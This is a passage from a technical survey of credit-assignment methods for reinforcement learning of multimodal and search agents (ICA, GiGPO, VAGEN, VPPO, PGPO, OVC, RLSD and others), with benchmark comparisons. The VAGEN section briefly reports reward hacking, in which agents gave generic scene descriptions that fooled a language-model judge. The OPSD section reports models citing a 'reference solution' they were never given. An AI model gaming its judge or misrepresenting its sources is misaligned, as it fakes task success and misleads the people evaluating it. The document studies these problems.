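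The differences are unreliable in small groups. Suppose three of eight rollouts succeed. If two successful rollouts and one failed rollout opened a page, it scores 2/3 − 1/5 = 0.47. If just one rollout opened a page and that rollout succeeded, the page scores 1 − 2/7 = 0.71, even if it was irrelevant. A page may also score well because agents that already have the answer open it to confirm the answer.

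Still, the scores do help identify which pages are useful. Pang and colleagues had a model answer questions using only 10% to 20% of the evidence from a trajectory. It was right 71.0% of the time with the highest-scoring evidence, 58.2% with a random selection and 50.2% with the lowest-scoring evidence.

On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 69.9% with ICA and 60.2% with GSPO. That is ten more correct answers out of 103. ICA also changed the reward for wrong answers and the weight of the final answer in training, so the page credit may not explain the whole gain.

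Screenshots helped even without ICA's credit assignment. Before any reinforcement learning, a model that read screenshots scored 66% on the benchmark xbench-DeepSearch, compared with 55% for one that read extracted text. The credit assignment doesn't depend on screenshots, because ICA identifies each page by its address and could match text pages in the same way.

### Repeated situations and cited turns

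GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization) finds turns in different rollouts that start from an identical observation, such as the same position in a game. It compares the actions taken from there and adds the result to each rollout's usual advantage. This needs no extra sampling, but it depends on the same observation recurring. That is less likely when the model generates different search queries in each rollout, and two rollouts that reach the same page may already contain very different information.

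The results on search are mixed. In *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO scored 38.2% on BrowseComp-Plus with a 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 33.3% for GRPO, but with an 8-billion-parameter model it scored 26.1%, compared with 27.7% for GRPO. In the *TRACE* experiments, GiGPO did worse than GRPO at both sizes.

In Yin and colleagues' own method, the model identifies important turns by citing them in the summary it writes when its context fills up. Training then strengthens the positive advantages of the cited turns in successful rollouts. Self-Credit also compares the citations with those in the rest of the group. A turn gets extra credit if at least two successful rollouts and no failed ones cite a matching turn, but no boost if both kinds do. If at least two failed rollouts and no successful ones cite a matching turn, the turn's penalty can increase.

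With the 8-billion-parameter model, Self-Credit scored 40.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with 32.1% for a method that writes summaries but gives every turn equal credit. Without the check against other rollouts, Self-Credit's accuracy fell to 28.9%, so the model's own assessment of its turns was not enough. The test had only 83 questions, though the scores for the full methods are averages over three training runs.

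### Estimating advantages at two levels

*VAGEN* keeps PPO's value network but changes how credit is passed back through an interaction. Ordinary GAE passes credit back one token at a time, so almost nothing from a reward ten turns later reaches the current turn directly. VAGEN first applies the GAE formulas to whole turns, treating each turn as a single action with its own reward. It calculates an advantage $A_t$ for turn $t$ using the value that the network predicts once the model has written that action. With $\lambda$ at 0.95 and no discounting, a reward ten turns later keeps 60% of its weight. A second pass gives $A_t$ to the last token of the turn and works backwards through the earlier ones, using the network's prediction at each token, so tokens in the same turn can get different advantages. The start of a long turn still relies heavily on the network's predictions unless $\lambda$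 is close to 1 in the second pass.

The method works best with a reward at every turn. In *VAGEN*, the model describes the current scene and predicts what its action will do. The trainer uses a language-model judge to compare both statements with the true state of the simulator. This comparison isn't available for ordinary video, which has no record of the true state.

Together, the new reward and the two-level advantages raised the average score from 0.76 to 0.82. The largest gain was on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, where the success rate rose from 0.61 to 0.79. Only one task, recreating a picture as drawing code, shows the effect of the two-level advantages alone on final scores. The score on that task rose from 0.78 to 0.79.

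In the training curves for the other tasks, Wang and colleagues report that two-level advantages without the new reward brought significant but inconsistent gains, and could make training unstable when intermediate rewards were sparse or inaccurate. Reward hacking was most evident with the two-level method. Some agents learned to give generic descriptions that the judge accepted in almost any situation.

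### Agents that search long videos

*Agentic Video Understanding* (Deng, Luo and Liu, 2026), a survey of video agents, calls credit assignment a central challenge because a sparse reward often can't show whether a success came from a reliable policy or an accidental shortcut. The best-known systems for long videos still reward whole trajectories. LongVT lets a model crop a video and look at the clip more closely. It rewards a correct answer, correct formatting and the overlap between the interval the model found and a labelled one. VITAL also fetches clips while it reasons, and it rewards correct answers and well-placed intervals. It is trained with a version of GRPO that adjusts for difficulty.

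Neither system assigns credit to individual turns. If a rollout finds the flour and then miscounts the eggs, a reward for finding the right interval raises the advantage of both the search and the miscount.

Video-MTR, another agent for long videos, rewards individual turns according to how relevant the selected frames are to the question. TRACE's measure of progress could reward each turn using only the correct answer, without labelled intervals, but a frozen model would have to interpret the fetched frames well enough for its probabilities to be informative.

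## Weighting tokens by how much they depend on the image or video

Turn-level credit usually gives every token in a turn the same advantage, and many multimodal answers consist of a single turn. In an answer about the eggs, the time "1:40" and the number "two" come from the frames, while much of the surrounding text would be the same for almost any cooking video. Several methods therefore keep GRPO's advantage for the whole answer but multiply it by a weight for each token, which is larger when the token depends more on the image or video. These methods need no labels, judges or continuations.

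### Measuring visual dependency

Visual dependency is how much the model's prediction of a token changes when the image or video is altered or removed. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning*, measure it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart:

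$$S_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, I)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t, I')\big) = \sum_x \pi_\theta(x \mid s_t, I)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid s_t, I)}{\pi_\theta(x \mid s_t, I')}$$

Here $s_t$ is the question and the text so far, $I$ is the original image, $I'$ is an altered copy, and the sum runs over every token $x$ in the vocabulary. To make the copy, the researchers divide the image into small patches and turn each one black with probability 0.5.

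Suppose the model is about to write how many eggs follow the flour. With the true frames, it gives "two" a probability of 60% and "three" 40%. With the altered frames, it relies on patterns learned in training, and the probabilities are 20% and 80%. The visual dependency is then $0.6\log 3 + 0.4\log 0.5 \approx 0.38$. At the next comma, the two predictions would be almost the same, so the visual dependency would be close to zero.

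The score is the same whichever word the model writes, so the miscount "two" and the correct "three" would both get 0.38. Visual dependency shows where the image affects the text, but not whether the model has read the image correctly.

Summing over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens takes a lot of memory. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates the divergence from the written token alone. If $r$ is that token's probability without the image divided by its probability with the image, the estimate is $r - 1 - \log r$. Over many samples this averages to the true divergence, but here it gives 0.43 for "two" and 0.31 for "three". The estimate rises when the image changes a token's probability in either direction, so the guess from habit scores fairly high even though the frames made it less likely.

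When Ye and colleagues had a small Qwen model describe 5,000 photographs, words for objects that were present had a higher average dependency than words for objects the model had made up. Huang and colleagues found that most tokens score near zero, and that the number of tokens falls roughly exponentially as the score rises. The highest scores mostly go to numbers, geometric terms and logical connectives.

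### Updating only the most dependent tokens

VPPO (Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization), the method of Huang and colleagues, ranks the tokens in each answer by visual dependency and trains only on the top 40%. It also gives slightly more weight to answers with a higher average dependency. Token $t$ in answer $i$ gets the advantage

$$\hat A_{i,t} = m_{i,t}\,\alpha_i\,\hat A_i, \qquad \alpha_i = 0.9 + (\beta_{\max} - 0.9)\,\frac{\bar S_i - \min_j \bar S_j}{\max_j \bar S_j - \min_j \bar S_j}$$

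The mask $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for the top 40% of tokens and 0 for the rest. The answer's average dependency is $\bar S_i$, and $j$ indexes the answers in the batch. The upper limit $\beta_{\max}$ varies from batch to batch.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 39,000 questions about images, using DAPO as the underlying method. These are the average scores over eight reasoning benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
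|---|---|
| None | 38.3 |
| GRPO | 53.1 |
| DAPO | 55.0 |
| DAPO on a random 40% of tokens | 54.8 |
| DAPO on the most uncertain 20% of tokens | 56.0 |
| DAPO on the most visually dependent 40% | 57.1 |
| DAPO with the weight for each answer only | 56.3 |
| VPPO (mask and answer weight) | 57.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the mask. The choice of tokens also matters, since a random mask of the same size gave no improvement. VPPO's lead over DAPO was smaller with a 32-billion-parameter model (64.6% to 63.5%). Scoring the tokens requires a second pass over each answer, which lengthened training from 15.5 to 17 hours for the smaller model. Training DAPO for the same 17 hours left its average at 55.0%.

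The method is sensitive to how it scores the tokens. When Huang and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the drop in the written token's probability, the average fell to 50.3%, well below DAPO. Whether they altered the image with noise, blur or a plain grey canvas made little difference, with averages of 56.4% to 56.5%. The choice of alteration may matter more for video, which they did not test, because neighbouring frames often show the same thing. If the flour stays visible in an unaltered frame, the prediction of "1:40" will hardly change.

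### Lower variance and the original objective

Huang and colleagues also give a theorem to explain why VPPO works. If $k$ is the share of tokens that the mask keeps, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{VPPO}}) \approx k\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2]\,\mathrm{Var}(g_{\text{GRPO}})$$

With $k = 0.4$ and $\alpha$ close to 1, the variance of the gradient estimate falls by about 60%, assuming each token adds about the same amount of noise. But this result depends only on how many tokens are kept, so any mask that keeps 40% of them gives the same variance, including the random mask that didn't help.

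Dropping tokens also removes signal. A random mask that keeps 40% of the tokens shrinks the average update to 40% of its size but reduces the standard deviation of the noise only to 63% ($\sqrt{0.4}$), so the signal-to-noise ratio falls. A mask that keeps 40% of the tokens improves the ratio only if those tokens supply more than 63% of the average update, and the theorem doesn't establish that visually dependent tokens do.

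It assumes that the advantage is independent of $g_t$, the direction that makes each token more likely. Since $g_t$ averages to zero, their product would too, so the average update would be zero and the model wouldn't learn. The assumption makes variances easier to compare, but it can't show whether the masked update still raises the success rate.

The masked update no longer follows the original objective exactly. If the mask depended only on the text before each token, the tokens it kept would still get the right update on average, and the others would get none. But VPPO's ranking also depends on what comes later in the answer, and with a single-token estimate it depends on the token itself, so even the updates to the kept tokens can be biased. This trade-off may be worthwhile, but the evidence for that comes from the benchmark scores rather than the theorem.

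The scores also suggest that variance isn't the main limit on VPPO. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 should cut the variance roughly in half, but it raised the average only from 57.5% to 57.7%.

### Softer weights

A mask treats the last token in the top 40% and the first one outside it completely differently, even if their scores are almost equal. PGPO (Perception-Grounded Policy Optimization), from Ye and colleagues, uses graded weights instead. It takes the logarithm of $1 + S_t$, rescales the results within each answer to a score $I_t$ between 0 and 1, and computes

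$$\omega_t = \begin{cases} I_t/\tau & \text{if } I_t < \tau \\[2pt] 1 + \beta\,\dfrac{I_t - \tau}{1 - \tau} & \text{if } I_t \ge \tau \end{cases} \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = \hat A_i\,\frac{L_i\,\omega_t}{\sum_j \omega_j}$$

where $L_i$ is the answer's length, $\tau = 0.4$ and $\beta = 2$. Before the final rescaling, a score of 0.1 gives a weight of 0.25, and a score of 1 gives a weight of 3. The rescaling makes the weights average 1, so PGPO moves credit between tokens without changing the total. Because the scores are so uneven, it can concentrate that credit heavily. If 90 tokens in a 100-token answer score 0.05 and the other ten score 0.7, the ten end up with a weight of 6.4 each and the rest with 0.4.

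On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, PGPO averaged 54.7%, compared with 54.1% for VPPO and 52.7% for DAPO. On the 3-billion-parameter version, the scores were 46.0%, 45.3% and 43.8%. Reducing the weights of low-scoring tokens helped more than raising those of high-scoring ones. On MathVerse, the smaller model scored 58.8% with DAPO, 59.0% with raising alone, 60.3% with reducing alone and 62.1% with both. Accuracy depended on the settings, falling to 56.1% when the threshold was moved from 0.4 to 0.6.

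Purely visual weights can neglect the reasoning between observations. A word such as "since" or "therefore" may depend little on the image, yet the model's choice there can decide which way the argument goes. *PEAR* (2026) adds weight at these points using entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. It approximates entropy by the negative log-probability of the token the model wrote. Let $\hat v_t$ and $\hat h_t$ be the visual dependency and this uncertainty, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 within the answer. Then

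$$e_t = \begin{cases} \left(\dfrac{\hat h_t - 0.5}{0.5}\right)^2 & \text{if } \hat h_t \ge 0.5 \\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad c_t = \hat v_t + (1 - \hat v_t)\,e_t, \qquad \omega_t = 1 + 1.2\,c_t$$

and a final rescaling again makes the weights average 1. For a token with a visual score of 0.1 and an uncertainty of 0.9, the entropy term raises the weight from 1.12 to 1.81. A token that already has a visual score of 0.9 gains much less, from 2.08 to 2.16.

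With the 7-billion-parameter model, PEAR averaged 52.7%, compared with 50.6% for GRPO and 51.6% for PAPO, which adds a term to the training objective that contrasts original and corrupted images. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PEAR averaged 46.3% and PAPO 45.1%. The main comparison doesn't include VPPO or PGPO, so it doesn't show whether adding entropy improves on the best purely visual weights.

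The baselines in these studies also differ widely. DAPO can become unstable late in training. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it scored 68.3% on MathVerse in the VPPO experiments, 68.0% in the PGPO experiments and 60.9% in the PEAR experiments. Huang and colleagues stabilised DAPO with an entropy penalty, without which it scored 60.2%. Ye and colleagues used a checkpoint from before the collapse, whereas *PEAR* reports the final checkpoint. The 7-point gap between the baselines is larger than VPPO's or PGPO's gain over DAPO on MathVerse, and the three weighted models scored within 1.4 points of each other.

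### A fixed total of credit

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Visual Credit Optimization*, design weights that resemble a softened version of VPPO's mask. Their method, RVCO, allots each answer of $T$ tokens a total weight of $m = 0.4T$, the same total as a mask that keeps 40%. It computes the single-token estimate of visual dependency and rescales it within the answer using the median and the spread of the middle half of the scores, so that a few extreme tokens can't set the scale. With $z_t$ for the result, the weights are

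$$g_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{z_t - \lambda}{0.12}\right), \qquad w_t = \frac{m\,\big(0.05 + 0.95\,g_t\big)}{0.05\,T + 0.95\,m}$$

The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is set so that the values of $g_t$ add up to $m$. Because this sum is fixed, a token can gain weight only if others lose some. With these settings, every weight lies between about 0.05 and 0.93, so no token drops out entirely.

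The researchers report accuracy@8, the share of questions for which at least one of eight answers is correct, so their scores can't be compared with the averages above. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RVCO reached 66.8%, VPPO 65.7% and GRPO 59.2%. RVCO also led VPPO by 2.1 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points on the 32-billion-parameter one.

Some of the ablations are hard to explain. In one, Qiu and colleagues made the weights average 1 instead of 0.4, and the score fell from 66.8% to 64.2%. If they did this separately for each answer, it would only multiply every weight by 2.5, and AdamW, the optimiser they used, largely cancels a constant factor. In another, removing the minimum weight lowered MathVerse accuracy by 3.5 points, although varying the 0.05 in the formula between 0.01 and 0.09 changed it by only 0.2 points.

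The comparison with GRPO on Qwen3-VL-4B is also unreliable. Three of the seven GRPO scores for that model (66.5, 65.8 and 72.3) are identical to those Huang and colleagues had published for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same benchmarks, although the two teams tested different models and scored them differently. Like RVCO, PGPO and PEAR keep the total weight fixed, so the case for RVCO depends mainly on how it spreads the credit, and the evidence for that is weak.

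### When the observation is right but the answer is wrong

All these weights multiply an advantage that may be negative. In one of the eight rollouts about the eggs, the model describes the video correctly but also counts the egg before the flour, and answers "four". GRPO gives every token −0.77. Suppose a third of the tokens describe the video and get a weight of 2, while the rest, including the mistaken count, get 0.5. Each token of the accurate description then gets −1.55 and each token of the mistake gets −0.39, so the correct part is penalised four times as heavily as the wrong part. Under VPPO, if the mistake falls outside the top 40% of tokens, training doesn't correct it.

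The weight VPPO gives to a whole answer has the same effect. Among failed answers, it increases the penalty on those that relied most on the image.

This is the central objection to weighting tokens by visual dependency, but it is weaker over many rollouts than it looks in one. The sentence that correctly places the flour also appears in successful answers, where a weight of 2 doubles its reward. Its average advantage under GRPO was +0.46, and doubling the weight in both kinds of answer raises this to +0.93. The noise doubles too, from a standard deviation of about 1 to about 2. On average, then, training still reinforces accurate observations. But the model learns faster from visual tokens, along with their noise, and more slowly from the others, which is the wrong emphasis for questions where it perceives accurately but reasons badly.

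### Calibrating the weights against outcomes

Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Visual Affinity to Learning Credit in Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, respond to the objection by letting the weight depend on whether the answer succeeded. Their method, Outcome-Conditioned Visual Credit (OVC), doesn't alter the image. It compares $h_t$, the model's internal state when it predicts a token, with its average internal states over the image and over the rest of the prompt:

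$$\rho_t = \cos(h_t, \bar h_{\text{image}}) - \cos(h_t, \bar h_{\text{text}})$$

The method first rescales the states. A high value means the model's state is closer to its representation of the image than to its representation of the text.

OVC combines $\rho_t$ with the internal state itself, scaled down where the model was confident, to form a list of features $z_t$. It then averages these features separately over answers with positive and negative advantages, giving $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$. A token's evidence is

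$$e(z_t) = 2\sum_k \frac{\mu^+_k - \mu^-_k}{d_k}\,(z_{t,k} - \bar\mu_k)$$

where $\bar\mu_k$ is the midpoint of the two averages and $d_k$ measures how much feature $k$ varies among answers on the same side. The evidence is positive if the token resembles those in successful answers. A successful answer's weights rise with the evidence, and a failed answer's weights fall with it. A final rescaling makes the weights average 1 over the mini-batch.

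Suppose successful answers have an average $\rho$ of 0.12 and failed ones 0.08, with $d = 0.02$. An accurate description of the eggs with $\rho = 0.20$ then gets $2 \times 2 \times 0.10 = +0.4$ from this feature. If the weights can range from 0.5 to 1.5 and the other features cancel out, the description's weight might be 1.1 in a successful answer, which changes its advantage from +1.29 to +1.42, and 0.9 in a failed one, which changes its advantage from −0.77 to −0.70. Visual affinity has no effect if the two averages are equal, and the opposite effect if failed answers have the higher average.

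This lightens the penalty on good observations, but it also biases the update. A phrase with the same visual affinity but no influence on the answer appears in successful answers 37.5% of the time, so its average advantage is zero under GRPO but about +0.10 with these weights. Like TAPO's correction for tool calls, OVC in effect adds a bonus for whatever tends to accompany success. The averages also cover many questions, so they can't show whether a particular description is true. A description that mistakes the sugar for the flour could look just as visual as an accurate one.

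Han and colleagues tested OVC with the GRPO variant GSPO. DelTA, another method in the comparison, also weights tokens by contrasting successful and failed answers, but without a visual measurement. The scores are averages over six image benchmarks:

| Model | GSPO | VPPO | DelTA | GSPO with OVC | Gain over GSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 58.67 | 58.74 | 59.76 | 60.71 | +2.04 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.59 | 62.85 | 62.92 | 63.98 | +2.39 |
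| Qwen3.5-9B | 68.92 | – | – | 70.78 | +1.86 |

The gains are consistent across the three models, and computing the weights took only 5% of the training time. But OVC led DelTA, the best alternative, by only about one point, which is about half its lead over GSPO. VPPO barely beat GSPO on the smaller model, which suggests its earlier gain of 2.5 points over DAPO doesn't carry over reliably to newer models and a different underlying method.

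The ablations use the 8-billion-parameter model and four of the benchmarks:

| Weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Equal (GSPO) | 60.42 |
| OVC | 62.72 |
| OVC without the visual feature | 60.52 |
| OVC weights averaged within each answer | 61.16 |
| OVC weights shuffled within each answer | 59.85 |
| Larger weights for higher visual affinity | 61.54 |

Shuffling OVC's weights among the tokens in each answer eliminates the whole gain, which is good evidence that OVC's choice of tokens matters. Averaging the weights within each answer keeps about a third of the gain, so part of the gain comes from changing how much whole answers count.

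The weighting in the last row is the kind the objection targets, because it favours visual tokens regardless of the outcome. It still provided about half of OVC's gain and did better than any other ablation. This fits the view that the extra penalties in failed answers mostly add noise and don't make the method fail. The second ablation is more puzzling, since removing one visual number from a list of thousands eliminated nearly the entire gain. Each score is an average over four rounds of sampling from a single trained checkpoint, which doesn't capture variation between training runs, so differences of a point or less may not mean much.

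### Weights that ignore the image

If uncertainty alone identified the important tokens, a method could skip the second pass with an altered image. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, develop this idea for text-only mathematics. They start from a token's forking value, which measures how much the choice of token can affect the outcome:

$$\nu_t = \mathrm{Var}_{x \sim \pi}\big[Q(s_t, x)\big], \qquad \sum_t \mathbb{E}[\nu_t] = V(1-V)$$

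$Q(s_t, x)$ is the chance of a correct answer after writing token $x$, and $V$ is the success rate on the question. In the second equation, the forking values along an answer add up, on average, to the variance of the final reward. In the egg example that variance is $0.375 \times 0.625 = 0.234$. Suppose a single token decides where the model places the flour. The model places it correctly half the time, and its chance of success is 60% when it does and 15% when it doesn't. The token's forking value is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.45^2 = 0.051$, more than a fifth of the total variance.

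Measuring a forking value requires continuations, but part of it is free. It equals the chance that two independent draws of the next token would differ, multiplied by a factor for how much the difference matters. The model's own probabilities give the first part. In measurements on Qwen3-8B-Base, it fell exponentially with $q$, the token's rank by entropy within its answer, where $q$ is near 0 for the most uncertain token and 1 for the least. The second part was roughly constant except at the very top of the ranking, where it was about six times as large. CreditFilter therefore uses the weight

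$$w(q) = \max\big(2^{-q/\lambda},\ \varepsilon\big)$$

with $\lambda = 0.10$ and a minimum weight $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for correct answers, and $\lambda = 0.14$ with no minimum for wrong ones. In a correct answer, the weight falls to a half for a token a tenth of the way down the ranking, and to a quarter a fifth of the way down.

Over three training runs, CreditFilter averaged 86.0% on MATH500, compared with 78.3% for DAPO. On the competition tests, it led by 10.5 points on AIME24 and 9.1 points on AIME25. Its answers were longer, so it trained on 2.1 times as many tokens in the same number of steps, but it also led when Zhao and colleagues compared the two at equal numbers of training tokens.

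Accuracy on AIME24 depended on the ranking. In one run of each version, it was 33.8% with CreditFilter, 25.5% with random ranks, 17.6% with the ranks reversed and 24.4% with DAPO. Part of CreditFilter's gain came from reducing updates from correct answers to questions that the model usually gets right. Without that reduction, it still beat DAPO on AIME24 but scored 79.2% on MATH500, below DAPO's 83.0%.

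On image questions, selecting training tokens by entropy seems to work less well than selecting them by visual dependency. In the VPPO experiments, training on the highest-entropy tokens gave at best 56.0%, compared with 57.1% for the most visually dependent ones. Huang and colleagues explain that a model can be confident about a number it reads from a diagram, so selecting by entropy misses that token even when the rest of the answer depends on it.

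Extra weight can have little effect on such a token, however. If the model assigns a 98% probability to the white powder being flour, nearly every rollout will contain the same statement, and training will have almost no alternatives to compare it with. A confident misreading would have a high visual dependency, but correcting it would require rollouts with a different reading, for example because they use different frames.

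The simplest weights depend only on a token's position. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *AVATAR*, train models on video with sound and give more weight to the beginning and end of an answer, which they associate with planning and with combining the evidence. If $u$ runs from 0 at the first token to 1 at the last, the weight is

$$w(u) = 1 + 0.3\,(2u - 1)^2$$

This gives 1.3 at both ends and 1 in the middle. Adding the weights to ordinary GRPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Omni from 48.1% to 49.0% on Video-MMMU and from 43.0% to 43.8% on Video-TT, but lowered it from 45.4% to 45.1% on OmniBench, a test that combines images, sound and text. Most of the full system's gain on OmniBench came from another component, which reuses earlier answers so that fewer groups have identical rewards.

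Kulkarni and Fazli also compared other weight shapes within the full system. Averaged over six benchmarks, accuracy was 45.0% with the U-shaped weights, 44.4% with weights that only rose over the answer, 44.2% with weights that only fell, 43.9% with equal weights and 43.0% with the most weight in the middle. A fixed shape can't adapt to where the evidence appears. If an answer places the flour first, counts the eggs next and then checks the count, the U-shaped weights give the least weight to the count itself because it comes in the middle.

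## Weighting tokens with a better-informed copy of the model

Visual dependency measures how the model's predictions change when it loses information. A trainer can also give extra information to a second copy of the model, run that copy over the first copy's answer, and see which tokens become more or less likely.

The copy in training is the student, and the better-informed copy is the teacher. The teacher's privileged information might be the correct answer, a worked solution or a better selection of frames. The teacher doesn't write an answer of its own. In one pass over the student's answer, it computes a probability for each token, given the same preceding text. If $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities for the token $y_t$, the difference is

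$$\Delta_t = \log P_T(y_t) - \log P_S(y_t)$$

Suppose the student assigns the miscount "two" a probability of 60%, and a teacher given the correct answer, three, assigns it 15%. The teacher's log-probability minus the student's is $\log(0.15/0.60) = -1.39$. This difference would be positive for a correct count and close to zero for most commas. Visual dependency, by contrast, gives "two" and "three" the same score.

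*Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes the ideal teacher, which predicts tokens as the student would if it kept only the answers that the verifier accepts. By Bayes' rule, this teacher's probability for a token $y$ in state $s$ is

$$\pi^+(y \mid s) = \pi(y \mid s)\,\frac{Q(s,y)}{V(s)}$$

The ratio $P_T/P_S$ is then the factor by which the token changes the chance of success. Placing the flour correctly raises that chance from 0.375 to 0.6, so its ratio is 1.6. Computing these values exactly is impractical, so trainers approximate them with a model that is given the answer. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* argues that this approximation works poorly when the reference answers are very short.

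### Imitating the teacher

On-policy self-distillation (OPSD) trains the student to match the teacher's predictions at every position in the student's own answers. *VASPO* (2026) gives the standard loss, which for an answer of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(P_T(\cdot \mid s_t, r)\,\|\,P_S(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

where $r$ is the privileged information and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. Only the student's weights change in response to the loss. Every token gets its own target, even if all eight answers in a group are wrong.

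The teacher's predictions may depend on information the student can't infer. A teacher given the answer "three" will favour it even if the frames show only two eggs, and the student then learns to write "three" without evidence. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of the method, considers privileged information safe if the student can reconstruct it from its inputs at test time. It also notes that a teacher given the answer stops expressing doubt, which makes it a poor example for a student that needs to check its work.

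Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that accuracy under OPSD peaked within the first 10 to 20 training steps and then fell. During the same run, the model increasingly referred to material that wasn't in its prompt. In one answer about a sample mean, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, though it had been given no reference solution, and began to express doubt about its own calculation.

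They prove that the OPSD loss equals the loss against an average teacher plus a term that the student can't reduce:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathcal{L}^* + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t})$$

The second term is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the privileged information. Yang and colleagues attribute the leakage to the noise that this dependence adds to individual updates. But matching the average teacher could also cause leakage. A teacher may write "the reference solution says" regardless of what the solution contains. Averaging would not remove the phrase, so a student that matched the average perfectly would still learn it.

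The student's score depends heavily on which privileged information the teacher sees. *Train Ahead, Distill Back* (2026) compared four kinds. The student scored 18.98 when the teacher had only the final answer, 20.83 with a reference solution from the dataset, and 27.50 with one of the student's own correct rollouts. It still scored 25.83 when the final answer was removed from that rollout. The final answer alone mostly changed the teacher's predictions for answer tokens and had the least effect on reasoning tokens. But a correct rollout can also mislead the teacher. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) notes that the verifier checks the result and not the reasoning, so the privileged text could be the rollout that mistook the sugar for the flour but still got the right answer.

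*Video-OPSD* (2026) adapts the imitation loss to video. The teacher gets the correct answer and frames from the interval that contains the evidence, while the student gets those same frames mixed with others. The student could therefore find all the visual evidence itself, although the teacher also has the answer.

### Letting the verifier set the direction

Yang and colleagues propose a different use for the teacher. In their method, RLSD (RLVR with Self-Distillation), the verifier determines whether to reinforce or penalise an answer, and the teacher affects only how much each token counts:

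$$w_t = \left(\frac{P_T(y_t)}{P_S(y_t)}\right)^{\mathrm{sign}(A)}, \qquad \hat A_t = A\,\big[(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,\mathrm{clip}(w_t,\,0.8,\,1.2)\big]$$

In a correct answer, tokens to which the teacher assigns a higher probability get more credit. In a wrong answer, the method inverts the ratio, so those tokens get a smaller penalty.

At the start of training, $\lambda$ is 0.5. If the teacher assigns "1:40" twice the probability that the student does, the token's advantage rises from +1.29 to +1.42 in a correct rollout and from −0.77 to −0.70 in a wrong one. The miscount "two", to which the teacher assigns a quarter of the student's probability, gets −0.85 in the wrong rollout. This weighting addresses the main objection to visual weights, that they penalise an accurate observation more heavily when the answer is wrong.

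If the model's predictions are consistent with one another, the ratio also equals the factor by which the token changes the probability of the privileged information. When that information is the correct answer, this factor measures the same progress that TRACE measures after each tool call, but it can be computed for every token from a single pass.

In one example, a correct answer about counting cubes, the steps that identified the relevant yellow cube and did the final subtraction received more credit than phrases such as "Looking at the image, I see". In another, a wrong answer about a bar diagram, the misread relation "3x = 28.5" and the resulting "x = 9.5" received the largest penalties.

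Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on difficult image questions, with eight rollouts each. These are the average scores over five benchmarks:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 51.5 |
| GRPO | 53.9 |
| OPSD | 52.5 |
| GRPO and OPSD losses combined | 52.9 |
| RLSD | 56.2 |

RLSD's largest gain over GRPO was on MathVision, from 48.8% to 52.7%. After 200 steps, it had also surpassed GRPO trained for 400 steps. RLSD needed only the final answers as privileged information, whereas OPSD used full solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model.

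These gains are surprisingly large for such a small change to GRPO. With $\lambda$ at 0.5 and weights between 0.8 and 1.2, a token's advantage can change by at most 10%. Most changes were smaller, because only about 3% to 6% of tokens reached the clipping limits. $\lambda$ also falls steadily to zero over the first 50 steps, so the last 150 steps are ordinary GRPO. Repeated runs would show how much of the 2.3-point lead over GRPO is due to chance.

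Yang and colleagues also claim that RLSD can't leak privileged information, because the teacher never changes the sign of an advantage. But over many answers RLSD has the same bias as OVC. Training slightly favours phrases to which the teacher assigns a higher probability, even if those phrases have no effect on the outcome. The bias is small and stops when $\lambda$ reaches zero, which probably protects against leakage more than the sign rule does.

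*VISD* (2026) applies the rule to video, with a teacher that receives a judge's feedback on temporal, spatial and logical errors. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps the full imitation loss alongside the outcome reward. *Rebellious Student* (2026) proposes reversing the teacher's signal to encourage exploration, so researchers disagree about whether a token the teacher prefers should get more credit.

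### A teacher with better frames

*OWLET* (Lv, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a better selection of frames instead of the answer. The student gets 64 frames spread evenly over the video. In a ten-minute video these are more than nine seconds apart, so the student can miss a brief event, such as someone adding an egg. The teacher also gets 64 frames, but only 32 are evenly spaced. The other 32 form eight short windows of four frames around the moments most relevant to the question.

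The evenly spaced frames provide context from the whole video that the relevant windows alone lack. On 1,000 test questions, giving Qwen3-VL-8B only the relevant windows raised its overall accuracy by 5.5 points but lowered its accuracy on questions about the video as a whole by 1.6 points. Giving it both the windows and evenly spaced frames raised the two scores by 13.2 and 10.2 points.

To see where the better frames matter, Lv and colleagues scored a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's correct answers under both views. Half of the total change in log-probability fell on 8.5% of the tokens, which is three or four tokens per answer, since the model's answers averaged about 40 tokens during training. For the 27-billion-parameter model, half fell on 5.2% of the tokens.

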